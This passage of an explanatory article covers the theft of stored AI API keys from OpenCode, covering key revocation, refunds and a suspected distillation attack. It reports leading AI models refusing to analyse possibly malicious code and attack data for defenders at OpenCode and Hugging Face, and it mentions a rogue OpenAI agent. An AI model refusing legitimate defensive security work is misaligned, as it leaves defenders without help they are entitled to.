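Safeguard, a software security company, advised creating replacement keys before revoking the old ones. This keeps applications running but gives a thief more time to use the old keys. A user who already sees unexplained charges should probably revoke first and accept the interruption. In either case, it is worth doing Safeguard's last check, which is to try the old key and confirm that the provider rejects it.

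Some users reported large charges, including one of $1,700. Anthropic revoked the Claude keys it believed were compromised, OpenAI restored credits used during the attack, and OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad announced refunds.

By contrast, Composio (2026), which connects agents to outside applications, deleted every Composio API key created before a cut-off time after its own breach in May, which it could do because it had issued those keys. OpenCode was storing keys that other companies had issued, so it had to rely on those companies and its users to cancel them.

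OpenCode linked the breach to a large "distillation attack", in which one model's answers are used to train another. Stolen keys would let someone collect those answers at the victims' expense, but Clubic reports that OpenCode had not confirmed this use of the keys. OpenCode also had not disclosed how many accounts or keys were exposed, how the attackers got in or how long they had access. The 1.4% can't be converted into a number of people without a user figure for Console, and the chief executive's claim of about 13 million monthly users was for OpenCode as a whole.

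According to *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, Raad said that advanced AI models helped with the investigation at first. Their safety restrictions began blocking requests once the team started examining code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions.

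Hugging Face had the same trouble in July. Leading US models declined to analyse its attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The restrictions have a purpose, since attackers have tricked models by claiming to do defensive work. But a company that plans to use AI in an investigation should arrange access beforehand, or keep a suitable model that it can run itself. Running its own model also avoids sending logs that may contain secrets to another provider.

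### Which harms can't be reversed?

Disclosure is the clearest case of harm that withdrawing access can't undo. A company can make a stolen key worthless by replacing it, but it can't recover what the thief has already copied with it. Nor can it replace people's names, dates of birth or medical histories. If the purpose of the OpenCode attack was distillation, the attackers still have the models' answers even after the victims get refunds.

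Whether other harms can be undone depends on how quickly the company acts and what it prepared. A bank may return a payment if the money hasn't been transferred elsewhere. A developer can withdraw a malicious package, but that doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed it. Deleted data can be recovered if a good backup survives, so the AWS and SANS specialists want backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage the agent's credentials can't reach.

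Once data has been disclosed, the company still needs to establish which data got out, warn the people affected and change what it can, such as passwords or account numbers. If a folder was open to outsiders for a week and the service kept no download records, the company cannot tell whether anyone copied it and should usually assume that someone did.
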